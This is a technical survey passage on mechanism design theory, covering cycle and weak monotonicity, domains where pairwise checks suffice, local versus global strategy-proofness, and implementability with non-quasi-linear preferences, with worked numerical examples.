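Carroll notes that rules satisfying stochastic dominance have the further advantage of not depending on expected utility theory. Anyone who prefers dominating lotteries has no reason to misreport, however that person weighs probabilities. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) uses dominance for a related reason. In its model, the rule picks a set of alternatives by lottery, and agents hold different beliefs about which member of the set will win. Applying dominance to the agents' rankings of sets gives a condition that does not depend on their utilities or beliefs.

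But dropping expected utility also undermines the use of direct mechanisms. Rivera Mora and Strack (2025), in *Information Without Rents*, prove that the revelation principle, which lets direct mechanisms replace all others, holds if and only if every type maximises expected utility. If even one type does not, designers can achieve strictly more by randomising over mechanisms that unfold in several steps.

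For example, suppose type 1 prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second pair of lotteries is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Type 2 prefers the chance of 4,000 in both cases. A designer first draws a lot that ends the process with nothing three times out of four, and otherwise offers a choice between 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. If agents who reach the choice consider only what is still on offer, type 1 takes the 3,000 and type 2 takes the gamble. Before the draw, type 1 therefore has a 25% chance of 3,000 and type 2 a 20% chance of 4,000. A direct mechanism that assigned these lotteries would not be strategy-proof, because type 1 would claim to be type 2.

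The same difficulty arises in sales mechanisms. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) cites a 1989 result by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that in second-price auctions the revelation principle holds in general only if bidders maximise expected utility.

Rivera Mora and Strack also find that randomized multi-step mechanisms can leave some types with no informational rent in many settings where agents don't maximize expected utility, though not when preferences are concave. IPM still applies to direct mechanisms for such agents, but a designer who considers only direct mechanisms would miss some possible outcomes.

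## How many misreports must be checked

Because Rochet's condition covers cycles of every length, economists and computer scientists have looked for domains on which cycles of two types are enough.

*Weak monotonicity* is cycle monotonicity for cycles of two types. A rule f satisfies it if, for all types θ and θ′,

$$\Delta(\theta,\theta')+\Delta(\theta',\theta)\;\le\;0,$$

so that two types never gain in total by exchanging outcomes. Put differently, if θ gets x and θ′ gets y, then θ would pay at least as much as θ′ to have x instead of y. Every implementable rule satisfies weak monotonicity, but some rules that satisfy it are not implementable, such as the one that gives goods a, b and c to three types.

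### Cycles of outcomes

If there are finitely many outcomes, no cycle with more types than outcomes needs checking. Mishra and Roy (2013) describe this as folklore in *Implementation in multidimensional dichotomous domains*. Suppose types 1 and 4 in a cycle of six get the same outcome. Types 3 and 6 each gain as much by posing as type 1 as by posing as type 4, so we can split the cycle into 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 without changing the total. If the long cycle has a positive sum, so does at least one of the short ones.

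With two outcomes, weak monotonicity is therefore always enough, whatever the domain. With more outcomes, it helps to look at prices. Let

$$\delta(x,y)=\inf\{v_\theta(x)-v_\theta(y) : f(\theta)=x\}.$$

δ(x, y) is the most that x can cost above y if every type that gets x is to be willing to take it rather than y. Likewise, y can cost at most δ(y, x) more than x. Weak monotonicity requires that δ(x, y) + δ(y, x) ≥ 0, so for each pair of outcomes some price difference satisfies both limits. Cycle monotonicity requires that the δ's around any cycle of outcomes sum to zero or more, so the designer can set prices that satisfy the limits for all pairs at once.

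Ten outcomes form 45 pairs but 1,112,073 cycles. A computer can search for the best chains instead of checking every cycle, but proving a result about every implementable rule requires another way to handle the long cycles.

### A fourth type

In the three-good example, types 1, 2 and 3 value (a, b, c) at (2, 3, 0), (0, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 2), and get a, b and c respectively. A fourth type with the average of these valuations, (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), would be indifferent among the goods, so it would lose nothing in an exchange.

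- If it gets a, type 3 gains 1 by exchanging c for a.
- If it gets b, type 1 gains 1 by exchanging a for b.
- If it gets c, type 2 gains 1 by exchanging b for c.

Whichever good the fourth type gets, the rule violates weak monotonicity. With three types, only the full cycle reveals that no prices work, but with the fourth type a single pair does. (An equal chance of each good would avoid the problem. It is worth 5/3 to everyone, so types 1, 2 and 3 would each lose 1/3 by the exchange. The lottery version of the example exploits this.)

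Sometimes the type that reveals the problem is a mixture other than the average. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the types (0, 55, 70), (0, 60, 85) and (0, 40, 75) get a, b and c, and again every pair passes but no payments work. The average of these types can get c without violating weak monotonicity. But the type (0, 54, 78), a mixture with weights of 32%, 46% and 22%, cannot get any of the three goods without a violation. For instance, it cannot get a, because it values c at 78 more than a, while the third type, which gets c, values c at only 75 more than a. A domain that contains every mixture of its members is *convex*, and such a domain always contains a type that reveals the problem.

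### Sufficiency on convex domains

In 2006 Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that weak monotonicity is sufficient for deterministic rules with finitely many outcomes on two kinds of domain. The first kind allows any non-negative valuations that respect a given ranking of some outcomes. In an auction of several objects, for example, the ranking might place a bundle at least as high as any smaller bundle it contains. The second kind covers auctions of identical units in which the value of each extra unit has an upper limit. The theorem applies whether or not the extra units must have diminishing value.

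When there is no ranking to respect, the proof of the first result is short. Choose any outcome z, make it free, and price every other outcome x at the most that any type getting z would pay to have x instead. At these prices, types that get z like it at least as much as any other outcome, and by weak monotonicity, types that get x like x at least as much as z. Now suppose some type gets x but prefers y at these prices. Raise its value for x slightly, and raise its value for z until it prefers z to x but still prefers y to z. The new type then gets neither x nor z, so it gets some other outcome w, whose value to it has not changed. But the new type would pay more than the old type to have x instead of w, even though the old type gets x and the new type gets w, which violates weak monotonicity.

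The proof works only if the domain contains the new type. Michael Saks and Lan Yu removed this restriction in 2005 by proving that weak monotonicity is sufficient for deterministic rules with finitely many outcomes on every convex domain. *Monotonicity and Implementability* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2010) extends the theorem to domains that become convex when their limit points are added, and to rules that use lotteries, provided that they use only finitely many different ones. The paper's supplement contains a proof that divides the domain into pieces.

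For each outcome x, let D_x be the set of types θ with v_θ(x) − v_θ(y) ≥ δ(x, y) for every other outcome y. Each D_x is convex and contains every type that gets x, so together these sets cover the domain.

1. Suppose that some type v belongs to all the sets. Then v(x) − v(y) is at least δ(x, y), and v(y) − v(x) is at least δ(y, x). By weak monotonicity, the two δ's add up to zero or more, so both inequalities are equalities. The designer can charge v(x) for each outcome x. Type v is then indifferent between all outcomes, and every type that gets x likes it at least as much as any other at these prices.

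2. Suppose that no type belongs to all the sets. Then one can find some sets with a common type and a further set that contains none of their common types. Because the sets are convex, a straight cut through the domain separates the further set from those common types. One side of the cut has fewer outcomes, and the other side has either fewer outcomes or less overlap between the sets. Repeating the step eventually leaves pieces that have only one outcome or are covered by step 1.

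3. Now join two neighbouring pieces, each with its own payments. Shift the payments on one piece so that a type on the cut has the same utility under both. By revenue equivalence, all types on the cut then do. A straight line from a type θ on one side to a type θ′ on the other crosses the cut. Along the line, the agent's utility changes at the rate f · (θ′ − θ), and weak monotonicity implies that this rate never falls. So U(θ′) is at least U(θ) + f(θ) · (θ′ − θ), which is the incentive constraint.

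The theorem fails without the limit on the number of lotteries. The lottery version of the three-good rule, which uses a different lottery for every type, is weakly monotone on a convex triangle of types but not implementable. By the theorem, any rule on that triangle that gives a, b and c to the corners and uses only finitely many lotteries violates weak monotonicity for some pair of types.

*Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments* gives a different proof of the Saks–Yu theorem. With a convex set of types, finitely many outcomes and valuations that are continuous in the type, a rule is implementable if and only if it is implementable along every line. When valuations are linear in the type, one can order the outcomes by how fast their value rises along the line. Each line is then essentially the single-crossing case, in which checking pairs of types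 is enough.

The theorem lets computer scientists leave payments out of their proofs about what strategy-proof rules can achieve. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026), for example, studies a designer who assigns tasks to machines whose owners privately know how long each task would take. Its proofs rely only on weak monotonicity, which implies that an owner cannot lose a task by reporting a shorter time for that task alone.

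Weak monotonicity resembles the condition that Roberts used for his theorem on affine maximisers, which requires a chosen outcome to stay chosen if its value rises relative to every other outcome for every agent. In an auction with two or more buyers who care only about their own objects, no outcome's value can rise in this way. Some other outcome always differs only in what one buyer gets, and the remaining buyers are indifferent between the two, whatever their valuations. So every auction rule satisfies Roberts's condition, including rules that no payments can make strategy-proof. Weak monotonicity avoids this problem because it applies to changes in one agent's type at a time.

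The theorems for deterministic rules don't cover the lotteries that a seller of several goods may want to offer. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this matters little for recently proposed auction designs, which use chance only to break ties.

### Domains with holes

Ashlagi and colleagues also prove a converse. If a domain has at least two dimensions and its closure is not convex, some weakly monotone rule with finitely many lotteries is not implementable. (Valuations that differ only by a constant count as the same here, because the constant does not affect any choice.)

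To illustrate the construction with the three goods, suppose that b costs 1 more than a, c costs 1 more than b, and a costs 1 more than c. No price list has this property, but each type can still compare the goods two at a time on these terms. Type 1 is indifferent between a and b and prefers both to c, so the designer can give it a. Similarly, type 2 can get b and type 3 can get c. The average type, however, finds none of the surcharges worth paying, so it prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

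We now remove from the domain every type with such a circular preference, and give each remaining type a good that it likes at least as much as the other two. This rule is weakly monotone. For example, every type that gets b would pay at least 1 to have b instead of a, and every type that gets a would pay at most 1. But the rule is not implementable, because it gives types 1, 2 and 3 the goods a, b and c respectively.

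When the valuations are plotted on a plane, the removed types form a triangle, and types 1, 2 and 3 lie on extensions of its sides. Ashlagi and colleagues show how to reproduce this picture on any two-dimensional domain whose closure is not convex. Such a domain contains three types with a small empty disc in the triangle between them. The construction places a triangular hole inside the disc, turns it so that the three types lie on extensions of its sides, and defines a rule with three outcomes around it. Each side of the hole marks the types that are indifferent between two outcomes at a certain surcharge. Lotteries are useful here because the sides could run in only a few directions if the outcomes were the original goods.

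This construction can fail in three or more dimensions. On the surface of a sphere, any loop of types can shrink to a point without leaving the domain, so a weakly monotone rule with finitely many outcomes cannot violate Rochet's condition along the loop. Ashlagi and colleagues instead use a domain with a prism-shaped hole, where a cycle of four types that jumps across the hole violates the condition.

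### Non-convex domains where short cycles are enough

The converse guarantees only that some rule fails, and that rule may have to use lotteries. Weak monotonicity can be enough for deterministic rules even on a non-convex domain.

Single-peaked valuations, for example, do not form a convex domain. Suppose an office can set its thermostat to 17, 20 or 23 degrees. The valuations (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4) are both single-peaked, but their average, (2, 1, 2), has two peaks. Debasis Mishra, Anup Pramanik and Souvik Roy proved in 2014 that weak monotonicity is nonetheless sufficient on this domain. *Weak monotonicity* (2019) explains the result geometrically. The condition is sufficient if, for any type and any other outcome that the rule uses, a straight line inside the domain connects that type to one that gets that outcome.

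Suppose (4, 1, 0) gets 17 degrees and (0, 1, 4) gets 23. The line between them leaves the domain. Weak monotonicity implies that (0, 21, 25) also gets 23, because moving from (0, 1, 4) to (0, 21, 25) raises the value of 23 by more than the value of either other temperature. Every point on the line from (4, 1, 0) to (0, 21, 25) is single-peaked, so an argument along this line shows that (4, 1, 0) cannot gain by reporting (0, 21, 25). Reporting (0, 1, 4) leads to the same temperature and the same payment, so (4, 1, 0) cannot gain from that report either.

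Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy prove a more general theorem for finitely many outcomes. Their main condition is that the domain is *simply connected*, meaning that any loop of types can shrink to a point without leaving the domain. Their example with types only on the three sides of a triangle violates this condition. They also require that the set D_x for each outcome x is connected or empty, and that deterring lies between types in overlapping sets also deters all other lies.

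Their main application is to *gross substitutes* valuations, which are common in auction and matching theory. A buyer with such valuations never demands less of one object because the price of another has gone up. In a simple case, a buyer can use only one of two objects, so the pair is worth as much as the better one. These simple valuations do not form a convex domain. If one buyer values only the first object, at 1, and another values only the second, at 1, their average values each object at 0.5 but the pair at 1. Rakesh Vohra had shown that weak monotonicity suffices in this case. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy proved that it suffices for all gross substitutes valuations when the rule is deterministic, which had been an open question. Ashlagi and colleagues had found that it does not suffice if the rule may use lotteries.

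### When cycles of three types matter

Mishra and Roy study *dichotomous* types. An agent with such a type values all the outcomes it finds acceptable equally and the rest at zero. For example, a department may value any job candidate with the right skills at 5 and all others at zero. If one type assigns 2 to a and b and another assigns 3 to a and c, their average assigns 2.5 to a, 1 to b and 1.5 to c, so it is not dichotomous.

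In the following case, adapted from an example of theirs, three types fail together although every pair passes.

| Type | Acceptable outcomes | Value | Outcome received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 4 | c |
| 2 | a or b | 6 | a |
| 3 | a or b | 3 | b |

Types 2 and 3 are indifferent between a and b, so a and b must cost the same. The price of a must be at least 4 more than the price of c to stop type 1 from claiming a, but type 3 will pay at most 3 more for b than for c. In the cycle, type 1 gains 4, type 2 gains nothing and type 3 loses 3, for a total of 1.

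Mishra and Roy define the rule behind these three types for every acceptable set and every positive value, so a test of pairs still misses the problem when more dichotomous types are added. The domain differs from a convex one in this respect. But checking cycles of three types is always enough if a dichotomous domain is *rich* in their sense. Such a domain allows any value in an interval that starts at zero, and for each outcome acceptable to anybody it includes types who accept only that outcome. This restriction excludes some auctions of bundles, because a bidder who accepts a bundle normally also accepts every larger one.

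On rich domains, Mishra and Roy also describe the implementable rules directly. Each outcome has a cutoff, and at least one cutoff is zero. An agent whose value is above the lowest cutoff among their acceptable outcomes gets an acceptable outcome with that cutoff. An agent whose value is below it gets an unacceptable outcome with a cutoff of zero. The rule in the table does not fit this description, since types 2 and 3 accept the same outcomes but get outcomes with different cutoffs, 5 for a and 2 for b.

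### Small lies and large ones

For complete mechanisms, the problem is the number of possible misreports rather than the length of cycles. With ten outcomes, a voter can misreport in millions of ways. In *A sufficient condition for the equivalence of strategy-proofness and nonmanipulability by preferences*, Sato (2013) asks whether a designer can benefit if people are reluctant to tell big lies. He requires only that voters cannot gain by swapping two neighbouring outcomes in their ranking, which leaves nine misreports to check. On the universal and single-peaked domains, this requirement is equivalent to strategy-proofness, so the designer does not benefit from people's reluctance.

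Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, proves the same for rules that use lotteries. Suppose a voter with utilities u considers reporting the ranking that belongs to utilities v. Move in a straight line from u to v, so that a fraction s of the way along the utilities are u_s = (1 − s)u + sv. Apart from ties, which a small change in v avoids, the ranking changes by one swap of neighbours at a time. Take utilities u_s and u_t, with s < t, that represent two consecutive rankings on this path, and let f_s and f_t be the lotteries the voter gets by reporting these rankings. If neither type gains by posing as the other, then

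$$u_s\cdot(f_s-f_t)\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad u_t\cdot(f_t-f_s)\ge 0.$$

Multiplying the first inequality by t and the second by s, and adding them, gives (t − s)u · (f_s − f_t) ≥ 0, because t·u_s − s·u_t = (t − s)u. Hence u · (f_s − f_t) ≥ 0 when s < t. So the original voter likes each lottery along the path at least as much as the next one, and therefore likes the truthful lottery at least as much as the last.

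The proof requires both that a given type cannot gain by imitating nearby types and that nearby types cannot gain by imitating it. When types are utility functions, the first requirement alone is not enough. Suppose there are two outcomes, x and y, and a rule gives people the one they like less, or y if they are indifferent. A sufficiently small misreport changes nothing for someone with a strict preference, and someone who is indifferent has no reason to lie. So each type has a range of small lies that do not help, but everyone with a strict preference gains from a larger one. The second requirement excludes this rule, because people who slightly prefer y get x and would gain by claiming to be indifferent.

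Carroll applies the theorem to work on voting rules under which a profitable lie is computationally hard to find. If a voter can easily compute the outcome for any given ballots, the voter can also try every swap of two adjacent alternatives in their ranking. On the domains that the theorem covers, if a rule is not strategy-proof, this search finds a profitable lie in at least some cases.

The same argument along a line works with money if the set of valuations is convex. Once the payments are fixed, checking each type against nearby types in both directions is enough, even if the mechanism uses infinitely many lotteries. If they are not fixed, the corresponding test is weak monotonicity between nearby types. The lottery version of the three-good rule shows that this test is not enough.

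Local checks can fail when the domain has gaps. In Carroll's single-peaked result, voters report rankings. If they report single-peaked utility functions instead, there are rules under which sufficiently small lies never benefit a voter but some larger ones do. *Local Strategy-Proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025) discusses a more extreme case, in which four candidates are placed on a circle and each voter ranks them by starting at any candidate and going round in either direction. None of the eight resulting rankings differs from another by a single swap of consecutively ranked candidates, so every voting rule passes the local test. But every strategy-proof rule on this domain that always elects a unanimous favourite is a dictatorship.

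Panda and colleagues ask on which domains every unanimous rule that passes the local test is dictatorial. They show that such a domain must have two properties. First, one can get from any ranking to any other by swapping neighbours without leaving the domain. Second, from any ranking, at least two different candidates can become the new favourite through a series of such swaps in which only the last swap changes the favourite. The domain of all rankings has both properties. The single-peaked domain lacks the second, since only the next level up can replace the lowest level as favourite in this way. The two properties are sufficient if the rule is fully strategy-proof, or if every locally strategy-proof and unanimous rule on the domain depends only on voters' favourites. It is not known whether they are sufficient in general.

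### Values that depend on other people's information

All these results assume that agents know their own valuations. A bidder for an oil field may not, because a rival's geological survey could change the field's value to them. Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, study mechanisms in which truth-telling is optimal whatever the others know and whatever they report. They show that even when types lie on a line, never giving higher types less is not enough to guarantee this.

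In their leading example, a seller has one good and two buyers, whose types can be 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. A buyer of type θ_i values the good at θ_i + βθ_j, where θ_j is the other buyer's type and β lies between 0 and 1. Take K = 4, so types are 0.25 apart.

If β = 0.2, a buyer of type 0.25 values the good at between 0.25 and 0.45, and a buyer of type 0.5 values it at between 0.5 and 0.7. At a price between 0.45 and 0.5, only the higher type wants to buy, whatever the other buyer knows. If β = 0.4, the ranges are 0.25 to 0.65 and 0.5 to 0.9. To sell only to the higher type, the seller would need a price of at most 0.5, so that this type always wants to buy, and at least 0.65, so that the lower type never does. No such price exists, so the seller must give both types the same chance of winning.

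The same is true of every pair of neighbouring types, so all types of a buyer must have the same chance of winning. This includes types 0 and 1, whose ranges do not overlap, because a chain of overlapping ranges connects them. Feng and Wu call such types *entangled*. In single-good auctions, an allocation rule is implementable if and only if higher types never have a lower chance of winning and entangled types have the same chance. In the example, the ranges of neighbouring types overlap when βK > 1, so as the types get closer together, even a very small β prevents a buyer's chance of winning from depending on the buyer's own report.

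For general outcomes, Feng and Wu extend Rochet's theorem. Their cycle condition uses the most that each type could gain from a lie, across all values of the others' types. With β = 0.4, type 0.25 could gain up to 0.65 by winning, and type 0.5 could lose as little as 0.5 by not winning. The sum, 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, is positive, so this pair violates the condition. In the auction, comparing types two at a time is again enough if gains are measured this way.

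The requirement also restricts when an auction can be efficient. If truthful reporting only has to be optimal when the other buyer is truthful too, the seller in the example can give the good to the buyer who values it more for any β up to 1. If truthful reporting has to be optimal whatever the other buyer reports, the seller can do so only for β up to 1/K.

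## When willingness to pay depends on what has been paid

Cycle monotonicity, weak monotonicity and the Groves formula all treat the value of an outcome as a fixed amount of money. The painting buyer has no fixed value for the painting, because she counts her remaining money double if she owns it. With 16 in cash she would pay up to 8 for it, because 8 with the painting is as good to her as 16 without it. Once she has paid an entry fee of 8, she will pay at most 4 more.

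### A rule that works only at low prices

Let a be going without the painting and b be having it, and let p be the buyer's total payment, including any fee. With 16 in cash, the painting buyer gets utility 16 − p from a and 2(16 − p) from b. Subtracting 16 from both gives the utilities of type 2 below. Type 1 is a quasi-linear buyer who values the painting at 5.

| Type | Utility from a | Utility from b | Outcome under the rule |
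|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −p | 5 − p | a |
| 2 | −p | 16 − 2p | b |

If a costs 0, type 1 is willing to go without the painting when b costs at least 5, and type 2 is willing to buy it when b costs at most 8. Any price of b from 5 to 8 therefore works. Suppose instead that the seller charges everyone an entry fee of 8, so that a costs 8. To keep type 1 from taking the painting, b must cost at least 13, but type 2 will pay at most 12, so no price works. In general, if a costs p_a, then b must cost at least p_a + 5 and at most 8 + p_a/2, which is possible only if p_a is at most 6.

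Rochet's theorem rests on adding up the incentive constraints so that the payments cancel. Here the two constraints are

$$-p_a\ge 5-p_b\quad\text{and}\quad 16-2p_b\ge -p_a.$$

Adding the inequalities removes p_a but leaves p_b ≤ 11, because a unit of money matters twice as much to type 2 when she has the painting. The sum therefore gives an upper bound on p_b, not a condition on the allocation rule alone. This bound is too weak to ensure strategy-proofness, since prices of 8 for a and 10 for b satisfy it, but type 1 would then take the painting.

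Adding up surcharges doesn't help either. When a is free, type 2 would pay 8 more for the painting and type 1 only 5 more, so the rule gives it to the type that would pay more. After a fee of 8, type 2 would pay only 4 more, while type 1 would still pay 5 more. The same two types therefore satisfy weak monotonicity at one level of payments and violate it at another.

The ordinal conditions still apply. At prices of 8 for a and 12.5 for b, type 1 prefers b and type 2 prefers a, but neither gets its preferred item. IPM therefore rules out the mechanism, but only at these prices.

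Whether preferences are quasi-linear can depend on how one models risk. Suppose a customer has 100 and will lose 75 with probability one half. If she maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, she values the gamble at 50 for certain, since 50² = 100 × 25, so she would pay up to 50 for full insurance. If she had already paid 20 for something else, she would pay up to 60, since 20² = 80 × 5. In the insurance model of Andraos and Ghossoub, customers follow Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which distorts probabilities but not money. A customer who gives the loss a weight of two thirds instead of one half would pay up to 50 whether or not she had already paid the 20, which is why Rochet's sums work in their model. The resulting test is as simple for maximum payouts as it is for deductibles. If contracts differ only in the maximum amount that the insurer pays out, premiums can support them exactly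 when that maximum never falls as the type rises.

### Implementable and strongly implementable rules

The rule for the painting is implementable because some payments support it. *The Implementation Duality* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 2018) introduces a stricter property. A rule is *strongly implementable* if, for every type and every utility level, some payments support the rule and give the type that utility. The seller can then set any one type's payment at any amount and still find suitable payments for the others. The rule for the painting fails this test when a costs 8.

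With quasi-linear preferences, every implementable rule is strongly implementable, because adding a constant to all payments leaves incentives unchanged.

The distinction matters to a seller whose buyers can leave. Suppose that leaving is as bad for either type as paying 10 for a. With quasi-linear buyers, the seller could raise all prices by the same amount until some type was indifferent between staying and leaving. Here the highest prices that support the rule are 6 for a and 11 for b. At these prices both types have a utility of −6 and strictly prefer to stay, but the seller cannot charge more without changing who gets the painting.

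A seller who cares only about revenue would abandon this rule and could sell the painting to both types at 13, which leaves type 2 indifferent between buying and leaving. But Nöldeke and Samuelson show that a seller's best mechanism may make every type strictly better off participating than leaving. This cannot happen if every implementable rule is strongly implementable, or if the seller's payoff does not depend directly on the buyer's type.

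Willingness to pay can vary with past payments without causing this problem. Replace type 1 with a second painting buyer who has 10 in cash, and who therefore gets −p from a and 10 − 2p from b. The price of b must now lie between 5 + p_a/2 and 8 + p_a/2, which is possible whatever a costs. Nöldeke and Samuelson prove that implementable rules are strongly implementable whenever utility has the form

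$$F(\theta,x)-h(x,p).$$

Such a utility function allows any income effects, but the burden h of paying p for outcome x must be the same for all types. The quasi-linear buyer and the painting buyer together violate this condition, because only the painting buyer finds payments twice as burdensome when she has the painting.

### A cycle condition without sums

In *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (2024), Jianrong Tian and Ju Hu extend Rochet's theorem to preferences that need not be quasi-linear. They replace the sum around a cycle with a calculation that tracks how much each type pays. A later version of the paper circulates as *Implementability without Quasilinearity*.

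Write u_θ(x, p) for the utility of type θ from outcome x at payment p, and let f be the allocation rule. Suppose type θ′ gets utility w from telling the truth. Since f fixes its outcome, w determines what it pays, and this in turn determines what another type θ would get by claiming to be θ′. Tian and Hu call this the generating function:

$$\Phi(\theta,\theta';w)=u_\theta\big(f(\theta'),p\big),\quad\text{where } p \text{ solves } u_{\theta'}\big(f(\theta'),p\big)=w.$$

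Φ(θ, θ′; w) increases with w, because lowering the payment of θ′ to raise w also benefits any type that poses as θ′. In the painting example, both types get the same utility from a, so Φ(2, 1; w) = w. Type 2 gets w from b when b costs 8 − w/2. Type 1 would then get 5 − (8 − w/2), so Φ(1, 2; w) = w/2 − 3.

To follow a chain of types, apply the function repeatedly, starting from the end:

$$\Phi(\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3;w)=\Phi\big(\theta_1,\theta_2;\Phi(\theta_2,\theta_3;w)\big).$$

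If θ_3 gets w, then θ_2 must get at least Φ(θ_2, θ_3; w), or it would pose as θ_3. Since θ_2 gets at least that much, θ_1 must get at least the amount on the right. A rule is *cyclically monotone* in Tian and Hu's sense if there are a type θ_0 and a utility level w_0 such that, for every finite cycle that starts and ends at θ_0,

$$\Phi(\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n,\theta_0;w_0)\;\le\;w_0.$$

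It is *strongly cyclically monotone* if this holds for every type and every utility level. Tian and Hu prove that a rule is implementable if and only if it is cyclically monotone, and strongly implementable if and only if it is strongly cyclically monotone. As in Rochet's theorem, the sets of types and outcomes can be arbitrary.

The condition for the cycle from type 1 to type 2 and back is w/2 − 3 ≤ w, which holds when w is at least −6, that is, when a costs at most 6. If a costs 8, type 1 starts with a utility of −8, and repeating the cycle raises this to −7, −6.5, −6.25 and so on. In Rochet's setting, each round of a bad cycle would add the same amount, so no payments could support the rule. Here each round adds less than the one before, and the utility approaches −6, the lowest utility at which the rule works.

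### Why the condition is enough

Necessity follows from the argument about chains, since around a cycle the lower bounds lead back to the first type's own utility.

To prove sufficiency, take the θ_0 and w_0 for which the condition holds. For each type θ, every chain from θ to θ_0 gives θ a utility, which corresponds to a payment for f(θ). Let θ pay the greatest lower bound of these payments. We need to check three things.

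1. The bound is finite. Some utility level ū for type θ would give θ_0 exactly w_0 from posing as θ. If a chain gave θ more than ū, adding θ_0 at the front would produce a cycle that gives θ_0 more than w_0.

2. θ_0 gets exactly w_0, since none of its own chains gives more.

3. Nobody gains by lying. Take any payment on the list for another type θ′. If we put θ at the front of the corresponding chain, we get a chain for θ, so θ does at least as well by telling the truth as by taking f(θ′) at that payment. Every payment on the list is therefore at least as high as the one that would make θ indifferent between the truth and the lie. The greatest lower bound of the list is then at least as high too.

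The proof uses only the fact that Φ is increasing and never adds one type's utility to another's. When a is free, the direct chain from type 2 to type 1 gives type 2 a utility of 0 and longer chains give less, so type 2 pays 8. This is the highest price that works, and Tian and Hu show that the construction always gives the highest payments compatible with the starting point.

The theorem needs one assumption, that some payment can always compensate for a change of outcome. Tian and Hu take this assumption from Kazumura and colleagues. It fails for a patient who would pay any bill rather than pay nothing and go without a treatment. No bill would make that patient indifferent, so one cannot follow a chain through that patient.

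With quasi-linear preferences, the generating function is

$$\Phi(\theta,\theta';w)=v_\theta(f(\theta'))-v_{\theta'}(f(\theta'))+w.$$

Each step of a chain then adds an amount that does not depend on w. Going round a cycle gives w_0 plus the sum of these amounts, and cancelling w_0 from the inequality leaves Rochet's condition. Since this condition does not involve w_0, it holds at every utility level if it holds at one, so implementable and strongly implementable rules coincide.

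Earlier papers also tried to extend Rochet's theorem. *On the implementability of contracts without quasilinear utility* (Ruiz del Portal, 2012) covers agents with one-dimensional private information and several actions. *Incentive compatibility in non-quasilinear environments* (Kos and Messner, 2013) uses conditions that are still sums of differences, which Tian and Hu think is why it only partly succeeded.

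The new condition and its assumptions can also be stated without utility numbers, using only the types' orderings over outcome-payment pairs. Given types θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, … and a payment p_0 for θ_0, let p_1 be the payment that makes θ_1 indifferent between f(θ_1) at p_1 and f(θ_0) at p_0, let p_2 be the payment that makes θ_2 indifferent between f(θ_2) at p_2 and f(θ_1) at p_1, and so on. The rule passes if θ_0 never prefers any of these new pairs to f(θ_0) at p_0. In the example, type 2 is indifferent between a at 0 and b at 8, and type 1 does not prefer b at 8 to a at 0. But type 2 is also indifferent between a at 8 and b at 12, and type 1 prefers b at 12 to a at 8, so the rule fails.

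### Prices and utility levels

In the quasi-linear case, the payments that support a rule solve the dual of a problem of maximising total surplus. Without quasi-linearity there is no total surplus to maximise, but Nöldeke and Samuelson found that part of the duality remains, consisting of two maps.

The first map takes a price list and gives each type the utility of its best choice. The second takes a utility level for each type and sets the price of each outcome to the highest payment that would still leave some type with its utility level. Suppose a costs 0 and b costs 9. Both types of buyer then choose a and get utility 0. At that utility, both would pay at most 0 for a, while type 1 would pay up to 5 for b and type 2 up to 8. The second map therefore keeps the price of a at 0 and lowers the price of b from 9, at which neither type wants it, to 8, at which type 2 is just willing to buy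 it. Applying the maps again leaves the prices and utilities unchanged.

For any list of prices and any list of utility levels, the following two statements are equivalent:

- At these prices, no type can get more than its utility level.
- Every price is at least as high as the one that the second map calculates from the utility levels.

Both mean that no type would exceed its utility level by buying any outcome at that outcome's price. Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a *Galois connection*. Nöldeke and Samuelson assume that utility is continuous, that the sets of types and outcomes are compact, and that for any outcome and any utility level, some payment produces that utility.

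The same maps describe a market in which buyers and sellers form pairs and bargain over how to share the gains. The sellers' utilities then take the place of prices, and a matching is stable if no buyer and seller could both do better by pairing with each other. Fahli and Galichon credit Nöldeke and Samuelson with establishing this general connection between stable matching and implementability.

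### Payments as solutions of a differential equation

When types lie on a line and everything is smooth, the first-order condition of Laffont and Maskin still holds, but the slope of the payment now depends on the payment itself. Let m_θ(x, p) be the marginal willingness of type θ to pay for a little more than x units when it has already paid p. Then

$$p'(\theta)=m_\theta\big(f(\theta),p(\theta)\big)\,f'(\theta).$$

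Simple integration is therefore no longer enough. Suppose buyers have 100 in cash and types between 0 and 1. They rank outcomes by the money they have left, multiplied by 1 + θx if they own x units. Their marginal willingness to pay is θ(100 − p)/(1 + θx). If the seller gives type θ exactly θ units, the equation becomes

$$p'(\theta)=\frac{\theta\,(100-p)}{1+\theta^2},\quad\text{so that}\quad 100-p(\theta)=\frac{100-p(0)}{\sqrt{1+\theta^2}}.$$

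If type 0 pays nothing, type 1 pays about 29.3. With these payments, a buyer of type θ who reports r gets 100(1 + θr)/√(1 + r²). This is highest at r = θ, so no lie, large or small, makes the buyer better off.

Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*, applied the method to any smooth utility function and to outcomes with several components, restricting themselves to rules that are smooth except at isolated points. They first showed that an implementable rule must satisfy

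$$\sum_k\frac{\partial m_k}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{df_k}{d\theta}\;\ge\;0,$$

where m_k is the marginal willingness to pay for component k. As the type rises, the outcome must on balance move towards components for which the higher type would pay more.

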